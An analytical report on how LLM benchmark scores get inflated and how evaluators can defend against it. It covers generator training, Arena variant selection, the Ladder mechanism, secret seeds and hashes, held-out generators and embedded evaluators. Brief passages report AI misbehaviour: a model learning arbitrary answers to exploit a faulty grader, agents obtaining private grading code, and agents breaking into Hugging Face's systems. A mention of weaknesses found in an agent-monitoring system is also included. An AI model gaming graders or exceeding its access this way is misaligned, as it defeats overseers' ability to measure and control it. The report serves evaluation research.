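The choice of practice material can also affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on samples from four datasets and found that its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 percentage points. Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model practises on that example, then on the test's own questions without their answers, and is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. When half the questions were held out, models did almost as well on that half as on the half they had practised on.

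Wang and Heckel applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba and several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions originally led by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost vanished once all the models had practised equally. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the output of a much stronger model and kept a consistent advantage. Equal practice can therefore distinguish some real improvements from familiarity with a test.

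Generated evaluations are especially suited to this correction because the evaluator can produce as much practice material of exactly the right kind as needed, then test every model on new items.

### Generators as training environments

Developers also have a good reason to train on generated problems even if they aren't trying to game a test. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires a large supply of problems that a program can mark, which a generator provides.

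In *Reasoning Gym* (2025), Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues released more than 100 generators for both testing and training. Larger collections followed, such as the 520 generators of visual problems in *TRON* (2026). A developer can now train on an evaluation's generator openly and in good faith, without breaking a pledge that covers only the evaluator's items.

#### Evidence that the gains carry over

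Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on one category of problems and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic problems raised its accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9%. Training on algebra or games slightly lowered its already poor score on a set of visual pattern puzzles.

They also trained two models on generated mathematics problems and tested them on established benchmarks. The Qwen model improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the Llama model improved by 1.1 points. Both gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, less than the standard error. The GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples and the MATH prompts had none, so part of Qwen's gain on MATH may have come from learning how to set out an answer.

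Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used a better design in *RLVE*. They reserved 50 of their 400 generators for testing, so that the test tasks, and not just the items, were new to the model. Accuracy on the reserved generators rose consistently as they trained on more generators, up to 256. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on all 400 and tested it on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. Its average score rose by 3.4 points, whereas continuing its original training with over three times as much computing power added only 0.5 points. The gain is modest, but it is good evidence of transferable ability because none of the generators was designed for those benchmarks.

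The effect also depends on which generators are used. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ordinary text and exercises, and in some runs replaced a fifth of this material with generated problems. Problems from their own 50 generators raised the model's score on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, from 33.1 to 41.7, but added less than two points on each of three other reasoning tests. Reasoning Gym, another collection of generators, raised the DROP score to 39.2 but lowered the average on a set of algorithmic tasks from 43.6 to 40.7. A third collection, SynLogic, improved neither score.

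#### Evidence that they do not

Gains from narrow training often stay within one kind of task. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) trained models on questions about what people in a story believe. Scores on some of the training datasets rose by 40 to 60 points, but the models did not improve on a different dataset about the same ability. They also struggled when the format of familiar tasks changed.

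*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that training on a single SynLogic puzzle improved performance on other puzzles of the same type but not on other types. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on two sets of puzzles greatly raised puzzle scores but had inconsistent effects on programming. Performance outside the puzzles first improved, then declined as training continued, which the paper attributes to the puzzles' fixed format.

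The variety of generators used in training could explain much of the difference between these results and those of Zeng and colleagues. A model trained on one or two generators can rely on patterns specific to them, but this doesn't work across hundreds. All of these experiments used small models, however, and larger models may generalise better from training on only a few generators.

#### Faulty marking

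Training on a generator's output can also raise a score without teaching any skill. Sileo and colleagues audited 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and found serious faults in 13. The grader for one task gives full credit to any non-empty answer. A model trained on this task can learn to answer with arbitrary text, and it will then get a perfect score on a test that uses the same grader.

The audit was not independent, since Sileo and colleagues were comparing their own collection with rival ones and had already corrected the faults in their own. But they reproduced each confirmed fault by hand, and one such fault is enough to make a task's scores meaningless.

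### When is practice legitimate?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it with altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude were better prepared for the thin air. The organizers did not ban it, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to prepare. Similarly, a developer that knows what customers want a model to do has good reason to train the model to do it.

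Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a broader version of this argument, which is that a model's ability to handle unfamiliar tasks may not matter much if developers can cover every common task in training. They accept such coverage as a valid aim but want developers to state it openly, because readers usually take a benchmark score as evidence about unfamiliar problems too. They also doubt that even excellent performance on familiar tasks amounts to an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

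The defence is convincing when the generated task is the work that people want done. A company that needs a model to plan deliveries under fixed rules loses nothing if the model has practised on thousands of generated delivery plans, provided the generator covers the situations the company will face. If the generator misses some of them, the model may fail like the agents in Frogs, which could win only the kind of level they had trained on. When models are compared, the defence also requires that they have had roughly equal practice. Altitude training was fair because other athletes could do it too. A company that trains on a generator without disclosing it gains an advantage that readers of its scores cannot see.

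The defence fails when the score is meant to measure a broader ability. Hardly anyone needs a model to solve zebra puzzles, and evaluators use them mainly as evidence of logical reasoning. A large gain after training on a million puzzles is evidence of better logical reasoning only if the model has also improved at other kinds of reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting results on a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. They also recommend regularly refreshing test items, but most of the gain in their own experiment would have remained if the new mysteries had come from MuSR's existing generator.

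## How can repeated access to a live evaluation be exploited?

A refreshed evaluation that stays open for years gives developers many chances to learn from it, even if they never see a future item. A developer can train on past items, which usually come from the same source as the next ones. The developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Most of the evidence on both practices comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots.

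Anyone can type a question into Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. Two anonymous chatbots answer, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Because users supply the questions, no developer can obtain them in advance. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength π and assumes that chatbot *i* beats chatbot *j* with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). The ratings use the same scale as chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes.

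### Learning from past prompts

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. This gave them data that outsiders lack, but also an interest in the outcome.

A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from many developers together received 29.7%. One reason is that the site showed some models far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. Entering more models also brings in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with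 three.

Arena's operators disputed an early figure for the share of open models, putting it at 40.9% in their reply. The paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides now differ mainly in which models they count as open.

Past prompts are useful partly because some recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. The mix of prompts also changes, which makes recent data more useful than old data. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

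To measure how much training on Chatbot Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with a different share of that data in the training mixture each time. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to judge each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Chatbot Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
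|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain was specific to the site. But MMLU is a poor control, because a model could become much better at answering open questions without learning any more facts. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a static test with a machine as judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. ArenaHard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with the site's own, although a model trained specifically for such prompts could be an exception. The experiment is good evidence that training on past prompts helps with similar ones, but it does not measure how many rating points this would add on the site itself.

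According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site shares conversations with developers of unreleased models "to help them improve their models", so a developer that trains on this data breaks no promise to the operators.

### Older LiveCodeBench problems as training data

Something similar has happened with LiveCodeBench. The research group Agentica and the company Together AI built DeepCoder, a programming model, by fine-tuning a DeepSeek model. Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview* lists LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to July 2024 among the training data. It reports that DeepCoder solved 60.6% of LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025. The original model solved 53.0% of them.

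DeepCoder's developers disclosed that they had fine-tuned it on older LiveCodeBench problems. This would have broken a pledge never to train on LiveCodeBench's items, since the older problems are still part of the benchmark. But LiveCodeBench's date filtering requires only that the test problems be newer than the training data, and their fine-tuning met that requirement.

The older problems probably contributed little to the gain. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), which used the same collection for training, reports that they made up 599 of the 24,269 problems, or about 2.5%. DeepCoder's Codeforces rating also rose, from 1,791 to 1,936, so at least some of the improvement extended to another contest site.

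Other researchers have since used the benchmark in the same way. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) trained on the same 599 problems and checked that none of them appeared in the later test period. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) divided LiveCodeBench's 1,055 problems into 600 for training and 455 for testing. A developer can also train on similar problems without using the benchmark, because the contest sites have large archives. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained an NVIDIA model on about 165,000 programming prompts from sites including AtCoder and Codeforces, then reported 87.2% on LiveCodeBench.

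DeepCoder's score may also be partly the result of choosing among versions of the model. Its developers, Luo, Tan and colleagues, tracked its LiveCodeBench score during training and used the best version from one stage, apparently judged by that score, for the final result. *Vector Policy Optimization* counts 279 problems in the later period, which gives a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. Luck could therefore have raised the best version's score, though successive versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the effect.

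### Publishing the best of many variants

Selection happened on a much larger scale before Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Between January and March, Singh and colleagues counted 27 anonymous Meta variants and ten from Google on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard, plus 16 more Meta variants on its leaderboard for images. They identified the variants by asking each one who had made it, so a few attributions may be wrong. The variant that Meta entered publicly differed from the model that people could download. Chatbot Arena's operators said, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that it had customized this variant to appeal to human voters.

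Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error with standard error σ. A single error is below 1.95σ about 97.4% of the time, so all 27 are below 1.95σ with probability 0.974²⁷, or about one half. The highest rating is therefore more than 1.95σ too high about half the time, and on average it is about 2.0σ too high.

The size of σ depends on the number of votes. For two evenly matched models, the standard error of a win rate after *n* votes is 0.5/√*n*, and one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points. If the opponents' ratings are well established, this gives:

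| Votes per variant | Standard error | Average excess, best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 points | 17 points | 22 points | 25 points |
| 3,000 | 6.3 points | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 5 points | 7 points | 8 points |

Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the table's 14. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but their paper gives them as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily, which is a fair criticism because the simulated gain depends directly on that spread.

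Cohere also tried the strategy on the real site by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, easily cover the difference. They do, but a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from this error. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

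A dozen points can matter near the top of a leaderboard. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten benchmarks from several fields of AI. In more than half of the comparisons between leading models, the winner's lead was negligible, inconsistent across tasks, or dependent on a few tasks.

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Arena also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Willison thought the operators had avoided the main problem in their first replies: developers could quietly withdraw the variants that did badly.

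### What a new test removes

Retesting the chosen variant on fresh votes removes the effect of luck. The developer chose that variant partly because random error had raised its score, by about 2σ on average. The errors in the fresh votes had no influence on the choice and average zero, so the variant's expected score on those votes is its true rating.

New items do not remove this bias if they are added before the choice. Even if all 27 variants had answered only newly written prompts, the best score would still be 2σ too high on average, because the bias comes from choosing by the score, not from familiarity with the prompts. A developer that tries 27 versions on this month's contest problems gets the same advantage. More votes or problems before the choice reduce the bias by making σ smaller, but they never remove it completely.

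The operator also has to discard the votes that influenced the choice of variant. If it merges *n* old votes with *m* fresh ones, a share *n*/(*n* + *m*) of the bias remains. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Suppose the best of 27 variants had 3,000 votes when it was chosen. Merging those with 2,000 fresh votes would leave three fifths of the 13-point bias, or about 8 points. Using only the fresh votes would remove the bias but raise the standard error from about 5 points to 8.

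In practice the variants differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true ratings and the random errors each have a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of 27 variants will score about 31 points above the average variant. Half of that lead is luck, which a new test removes. The other half is a real ability to win votes on Chatbot Arena, and it remains however many new votes are collected. That ability may still be shallow generalization, which only a control benchmark could reveal.

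### Why feedback wears out a fixed test

Selection becomes more powerful when a developer uses each score to design its next attempt. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) analysed this problem for competitions where participants repeatedly submit answers to a fixed test.

If a participant fixes all *k* submissions in advance, the chance that any score on *n* items misses its true value by more than ε is at most 2*k* × *e*^(−2ε²*n*). The largest likely error grows only as √((log *k*)/*n*), so even thousands of submissions increase it by a limited amount. This guarantee fails when later submissions depend on earlier scores.

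Blum and Hardt show that a participant can exploit a live evaluation without any knowledge of the subject. The participant submits random answers to a list of yes-or-no questions many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each of these agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The gap between the measured score and true accuracy grows with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of questions. With 400 random submissions on 4,000 questions, the combined answers would get roughly 57% right, but only 50% on any other questions.

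New items defeat this attack because the hidden answers change. The danger remains while items are in use, and LiveBench can keep an item in use for six months. On Chatbot Arena, developers can also learn the voters' tastes, which change much more slowly than the prompts.

The Ladder mechanism limits what each score reveals. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a participant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many submissions it makes, and small lucky fluctuations usually reveal nothing. Blum and Hardt prove that the error then grows with at most the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. In their simulated attack, scores became badly inflated under the rules of Kaggle, a competition website, but stayed nearly correct under the Ladder. When they reran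 a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions using the Ladder, the ranking hardly changed. This suggests that the Ladder has few side effects, but the competition had suffered little overfitting, so the rerun did not test how well the Ladder prevents it.

The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a developer with 27 accounts would require about 27 times as many items. Blum and Hardt also prove that no scoring rule can avoid an error of about √(log *k*/*n*) from ordinary luck, even when the participant fixes every submission in advance.

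### Adding items that current models fail

Some operators refresh a test by asking people to find questions that the current best model gets wrong, adding those questions to the data, and letting developers train the next model on the expanded data. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* whether models keep improving under this procedure.

Their analysis generously assumes that a perfect solution exists, that people find all of a model's errors, and that developers always produce a model that errs on at most a small share ε of the current data. If developers could reach zero errors on that data, no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, so a majority vote of three models would always be right. With imperfect models, the vote still reduces the error to the order of ε² if the initial data resembles the real cases closely enough. For an ε of 10%, that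 is on the order of 1%.

Further rounds may not reduce the error. Shirali and colleagues prove that, however many rounds are run, the error can stay at or above ε²/8, because later models can lose what earlier ones had learned. In simulations with image and language data, the error also levelled off above zero. A more complicated design, which runs three rounds three times and combines the results, reduces the error to the order of ε³.

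Wrong answers in the data make this problem worse. If the share of randomly labelled items exceeds ε, these items can become a substantial part of the data, because every model fails them. Operators who choose items because models fail them are therefore likely to collect broken ones, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

This theory concerns whether a benchmark leads to better models and does not cover developers who try to game the scores. But it does mean that adding rounds of hard items cannot replace testing models on a representative sample.

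### Rules an operator can enforce

An operator that runs the tests itself can limit selection without relying on developers' honesty. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every variant's score permanently and cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time. The highest score among three equally good variants is only about 0.85σ too high on average, or 5 points after 3,000 votes. But a developer could still test three new variants every week, so the cap has to cover every variant it tests before a release. If the operator also publishes all the scores, readers can estimate how much luck raised the best one.

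Both rules fail if a developer enters variants through partners or under other names. They also do not cover a developer's private tests. A developer can compare hundreds of variants on old prompts, with a language model as the judge, and submit only the winner. Luck in those private tests will not raise the winner's official score, but the score will rise if the variant is really better at pleasing the site's voters.

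Scoring a released model only on fresh votes is a stronger rule, because it works no matter how many variants the developer tried or where. But a developer disappointed with the score can release another version and try again. Arena's policy partly addresses this, since the site will not stop the test of a public model once it has begun. The rule also requires the tested model to be the one people use. For models that appear on the site shortly before their release, Arena asks the developer to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. It removes the model if it finds a difference, but the evaluation again depends partly on the developer's promise.

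Operators have the least control over whether developers learn from past items, because they cannot withhold a prompt from the company whose servers have to answer it. They could publish the prompts to give every developer the same data, which would even out the advantage, but the scores would not measure general ability any better.

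## Can the generator be kept secret or changed often enough?

An operator cannot stop a developer from studying past test items, but it can try to make future items hard to predict from them. It can keep the generator's code secret, change the code between versions, or publish the code and keep only the seeds secret. It can also hold back a second generator to check whether a model has only learned patterns specific to the first.

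### Hiding and rewriting the code

White and colleagues keep LiveBench's generation scripts private and change a script each time they write new questions, so that the questions become harder and follow a different pattern.

Published questions reveal much of the generator behind them. LiveBench has 50 zebra puzzles. If its generator used a clue type in only 5% of puzzles, that type would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of appearing at least once in the 50. A developer could therefore identify nearly all the common clue types, and a programmer or a language model could write a similar generator from them. Hiding the code mainly protects rare features, since a clue type used in 1% of puzzles would have only about a 40% chance of appearing.

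White and colleagues' own paper reveals more. They built their zebra generator on code that someone else had already published. For the instruction-following tasks, the paper lists the four possible requests (such as summarizing a news article) and the 16 kinds of instruction that a script can add, such as a word limit. For the spelling task, it gives the probability that a script misspells each word, which ranges from 50% to 70%. Readers need some of this detail to judge what the test measures, but a developer could use it to imitate these tasks without seeing the code.

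Rewriting a generator should help more than hiding it, provided the changes affect what a developer could have learned. If the puzzles only become larger, a model trained on the old ones will probably keep much of its advantage. Changing the format may remove more of that advantage. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stopped listing the answer options in MMLU, the newer models' lead almost disappeared.

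LiveBench's first two updates provide little evidence about whether rewriting helps. The first added 90 questions, 50 of them handwritten, and replaced none. The second replaced only mathematics questions, 132 of the benchmark's 1,000. A script can produce new questions for nearly every task in minutes, but a person still has to think of a worthwhile change to the script.

### Publishing items that a model cannot learn from

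When a language model reads a question, it computes sets of numbers for each word or part of a word and stores some of them to use in writing the answer. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose hiding the text of test questions by publishing these stored numbers instead. A model could answer from them, but ordinary training methods need the original words.

Under this proposal, one model's stored numbers are useless to another until someone translates them, and the paper relies on research into aligning models' internal representations for the translation. Outsiders could not load the numbers into a closed model without the company's help. More fundamentally, a model that can answer a question from its stored numbers can probably also repeat the question on request, which would give a developer the text. The scheme would protect only the items in the test itself. Al-Lawati and colleagues would publish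 a representative sample of items in plain text to help with translation, and a developer could use that sample to write similar ones.

### A secret key and a published hash

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) publishes its generators but keeps the seeds secret. Its ten generators produce medical physics calculations, such as finding the machine setting that delivers a prescribed dose of radiation. Five of them also produce an answer attributed to a colleague, which the model has to check. That answer is correct half the time and otherwise contains one planted error. The model sees either the colleague's full worksheet or only the final result.

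| Public | Secret |
|---|---|
| The generators and the marking program | A 32-byte key |
| 600 practice items, made from seeds 0 to 9 | 1,200 test items |
| Hashes of the test items and the software | The models' responses to the test items |

A standard cryptographic function derives the test seeds from the key. There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible keys, so a developer that has the generators cannot work out which test items they will produce. A developer could work them out for BeyondBench, because its seed is public. Nusrat runs the test for developers that submit a model and reports only overall results.

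The published 256-bit hash commits Nusrat to one set of items without revealing them. Changing any item would change the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second set with the same one. If Nusrat later discloses the key, anyone can regenerate the items, compute their hash and confirm that nobody replaced any of them after seeing the scores. Separate hashes of the software commit Nusrat to the wording of the questions and the marking rules.

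A hash doesn't prove anything about what happened before it was published. An evaluator could generate 100 tests from 100 keys, try a favoured model on each, and commit to the test on which it did best. To rule this out, the evaluator could publish a hash of the key and then generate the test from that key combined with a number nobody controls, such as the following week's lottery result. A hash also doesn't prove that the key has stayed secret or that the stored answers are right. Nusrat withholds the models' responses because they repeat the questions, so outsiders cannot check the marking.

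Committing to the items also preserves their faults. After testing the models, Nusrat found that some questions about radiation shielding departed from the official report they were based on or left out an assumption needed to solve them. Twelve answers that the program had marked wrong followed the report. Nusrat kept the original marking, published the effect of accepting those answers, and left the corrections for the next version. This makes the scores slightly less accurate, but readers can see exactly what changed and why.

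### What a new key cannot undo

If the test items leak, a new key immediately produces 1,200 others, and any benefit from memorizing the old ones disappears. A new key helps much less against a developer that has trained on the generators, which Nusrat also offers for use in reinforcement learning. Such a developer can make millions of items from its own seeds, and the new test items will be of exactly the same kind. Nusrat acknowledges that a new key solves this problem "only in part". It may solve little of it, because in the murder-mystery experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, nearly all of the gain from training extended to mysteries the model had not trained on.

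MedPhysBench contains several patterns that a model could learn without learning any physics. Planted errors often omit a factor, which makes the worksheet shorter. Nusrat calculated that a rule based only on length would catch 38% of the planted errors, and up to 79% in one group of items, while wrongly flagging at most 2% of the correct worksheets in any group. In the easiest worksheets about CT scans, the word "pitch" appears in 54% of the faulty ones and none of the correct ones. The hardest items about calibrating a radiation beam have such similar answers that giving the same answer to every item would pass 29% of them.

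All these patterns would carry over to a test made with a new key. Nusrat did not train a model on the generators, so the figures measure what a model could exploit, not whether any model has done so. Nusrat suggests varying the layout and length of the correct worksheets in a later version, which would mean changing the generators themselves.

### Testing with a generator the developer has never had

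A *held-out generator* is one whose output and code the developer has never had. An evaluator can use it to estimate how much of a model's score comes from familiarity with a public generator. The two generators should test the same ability, but their items should differ in wording, layout and structure. They will rarely be equally difficult, so the evaluator also needs scores from models that have not trained on either. Suppose the results are as follows:

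| | Public generator | Held-out generator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the comparison models | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| New model | 80% | 62% | 18 points |

The comparison models scored about five points lower on the held-out items than on the public generator's items, so the held-out items are probably about that much harder. The new model's score dropped 13 points more than theirs, which suggests that much of its high score on the public generator comes from narrow training. It still did better than the comparison models on the held-out items, so it probably has some real advantage too.

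With 500 items from each generator, the standard error of the new model's gap is about 2.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the extra 13 points. But models have different strengths, so the gap will vary somewhat even among models that have trained on neither generator. The evaluator therefore needs enough comparison models to know how much it usually varies.

Researchers have already used parts of this design. Zeng and colleagues reserved some generators, but they were checking their own training method and held both sets of generators themselves. Epoch AI's held-out FrontierMath problems serve a narrower purpose because they come from the same project as the other problems, so a developer that had practised on similar problems would do better on both sets.

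A held-out generator is more useful if it is written by different people from those who wrote the first. Nusrat checked every calculation in MedPhysBench with a second program, and the two programs agreed almost perfectly on 60,000 items, but both used the faulty shielding rule because they followed the same specification. Two generators written by one team could similarly share patterns of wording and structure, and a model that had learned those patterns from the first would also do well on the second.

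Evaluators can make a similar comparison within one benchmark. MedPhysBench items that show only the colleague's final result contain none of the clues found in the worksheets. If training on the generators makes a model much better at finding errors in worksheets but no better at judging results shown without a worksheet, the model has probably learned the clues.

Each test of a closed model gives its developer more of the held-out generator's items to study. Evaluators can make a held-out generator last longer by using it rarely and in small samples, or by saving it for models they can run on their own computers. A control benchmark can be public, but developers can then practise for it too. An evaluator that wants to repeat the check for every major release will eventually need a new generator, which takes far more work to make than a new key.

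### Keeping scores comparable

Changing a generator usually changes the difficulty of the test, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. This is one reason Al-Lawati and colleagues object to constantly updated benchmarks. LiveBench reruns the models on its leaderboard, which keeps the current ranking fair and can show how much harder the test has become.

If a model scored 60% on the old version and the same unchanged model scores 54% on the new one, the new version is about six points harder for that model. A new model that scores 58% on the new version would then have scored roughly 64% on the old one, provided the extra difficulty affects both models equally.

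This assumption is reasonable for similar scores near the middle of the scale but fails near the top. It implies that a model with 92% on the new version would have scored 98% on the old one, so the easier questions would have eliminated three quarters of its errors. A more realistic assumption is that the new version multiplies every model's odds of success by the same factor. The unchanged model's odds fell from 60:40 (1.50) to 54:46 (1.17), a factor of 0.78. Dividing the new models' odds by 0.78 still converts 58% to about 64%, but it converts 92% to only 94%.

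The conversion is also imprecise. With 500 questions in each version, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The converted score depends on three such scores, so its standard error is about 3.8 points if their errors are independent. The 64% therefore has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, a range that includes the old model's 60%. Averaging the change over several unchanged models would make the conversion more precise. Where possible, the operator should compare two models directly on the new version and convert scores only for models it can no longer run.

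Contamination can also distort the conversion. The unchanged model may have trained on the old generator's output, which gave it an advantage that shrank when the generator changed. If that lost advantage accounts for four of the six points, the new version is only two points harder, and the new model's 58% corresponds to 60% on the old version. The operator would have credited the new model with four points of progress it hadn't made. Models that finished training before the benchmark existed are therefore the best ones to rerun.

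Evaluators who rerun a model also assume that it has stayed the same. Nusrat retested five models one day later with the same items and settings, and all five scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on the calculations. No single drop was statistically significant, and Nusrat could not tell whether the drops came from chance or from a change in how the hosting companies ran the models. A drift of this size could explain a good part of an apparent six-point change in difficulty. Evaluators can largely avoid the problem by running downloaded models with fixed settings.

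Cost is rarely the obstacle when the questions are short. Nusrat's main tests of 12 models cost $108.51 in total. But old models may no longer be available because companies withdraw them.

#### Anchor items

An operator that cannot rerun old models can keep some items the same in every version. Suppose the old model scored 50% on these anchor items and 60% on the rest of the old version. The new model scores 54% on the anchors and 58% on the rest of the new version. It appears to be about four points better than the old model, which again puts it at roughly 64% on the old scale.

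Anchor items are static, so they bring back the original problem. They have to stay secret for years, but the operator sends them to a developer each time it tests a closed model. If the new model has trained on them, its higher anchor score will look like greater ability, and the operator will conclude that the new version of the test is harder than it is. The operator could instead keep one generator unchanged and draw new anchors from it with a new key each time. This prevents memorization and keeps the average difficulty steady, but a developer can still train models on that generator's style.

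Human exams have long used anchor items to put different versions on the same scale, a procedure called equating. They have also had trouble with memorized questions. In 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to take the new computerized GRE, a US graduate admissions exam, and they memorized many of the questions. ETS, which runs the exam, temporarily offered it less often and sued Kaplan. Testing organizations commonly limit how often a question appears, and some produce variants from templates, much as GSM-Symbolic does. They often include new, unscored questions in real exams to find out how hard those questions are.

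These methods work less well for AI. A human candidate may remember a few questions, whereas an AI company can keep an exact copy of every item it receives. An exam may also have thousands of candidates whose answers show how difficult a new question is, while a benchmark may have results from only a few dozen models, many of them closely related.

### Who keeps the secrets?

Under these defences, evaluators hold code, keys or unused items that could help a developer raise its scores. Outsiders have to trust them not to leak this material or use it to favour a particular company. FrontierMath's sponsor gained access to the test, and LiveBench has a different potential conflict of interest. The AI company Abacus.AI sponsored LiveBench and employed several of its creators, but also has models on the leaderboard. In the LiveBench paper, the company's Dracarys2 72B ranked 14th of 40 models overall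 and fourth in programming. There is no sign that Abacus.AI exploited its position, but it was better placed than its competitors to train on the output of the private scripts.

MedPhysBench appears to have no such conflict, since none of the companies whose models it tested took part in the work. But Nusrat holds a residency at Prime Intellect, whose platform hosts the benchmark and ran all the tests. The platform generates the items from the key, so developers and readers also have to trust Prime Intellect's security.

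Evaluators must also keep their secrets from the models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained private grading code during events covered in the AI newsletter issue *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Nusrat keeps the key out of item names, records and logs, and tested the models without tools, so they could not search for it. A test of software agents needs stronger separation, because the agents must be able to run commands. The evaluator can keep the key and the marking program on a separate computer that receives only the agent's finished work.

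Having different organizations keep separate secret generators would reduce reliance on any one evaluator. If two groups each had their own generator to test the same ability, a leak from one could show up as an unusually large gap between a model's two scores.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator with access to a company's training records could look for contamination directly. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Until recently, most outside evaluators tested models only through an API. Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already host outside inspectors.

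The paper is mainly about the risks from companies' internal use of AI, and it recommends starting with agent monitoring, agent restrictions, and model alignment. The same access could also help verify a no-train pledge. An evaluator could search the training data for a benchmark's items and its generator's output, and ask staff why they chose particular practice material. Results from a held-out generator can suggest that a model was trained narrowly, but only internal records or testimony are likely to show whether the company intended this.

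Charnock and colleagues expect on-site evaluators to be able to follow up unexpected findings, and they think it is safer for companies to show sensitive material in their own offices than to send it out. They recognize that companies may worry about trade secrets, embarrassing discoveries and staff time, and they suggest supervising the evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before moving to certain other jobs.

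The proposed terms are meant to protect the evaluators' independence. The company would have to give a reason for refusing any information the evaluators request. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep control of the text. The company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. These terms would make interference easier to see, but an evaluator that depends on a company for future access would still have a reason to avoid offending it.

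Early assessments were useful but small. In March 2026, one employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

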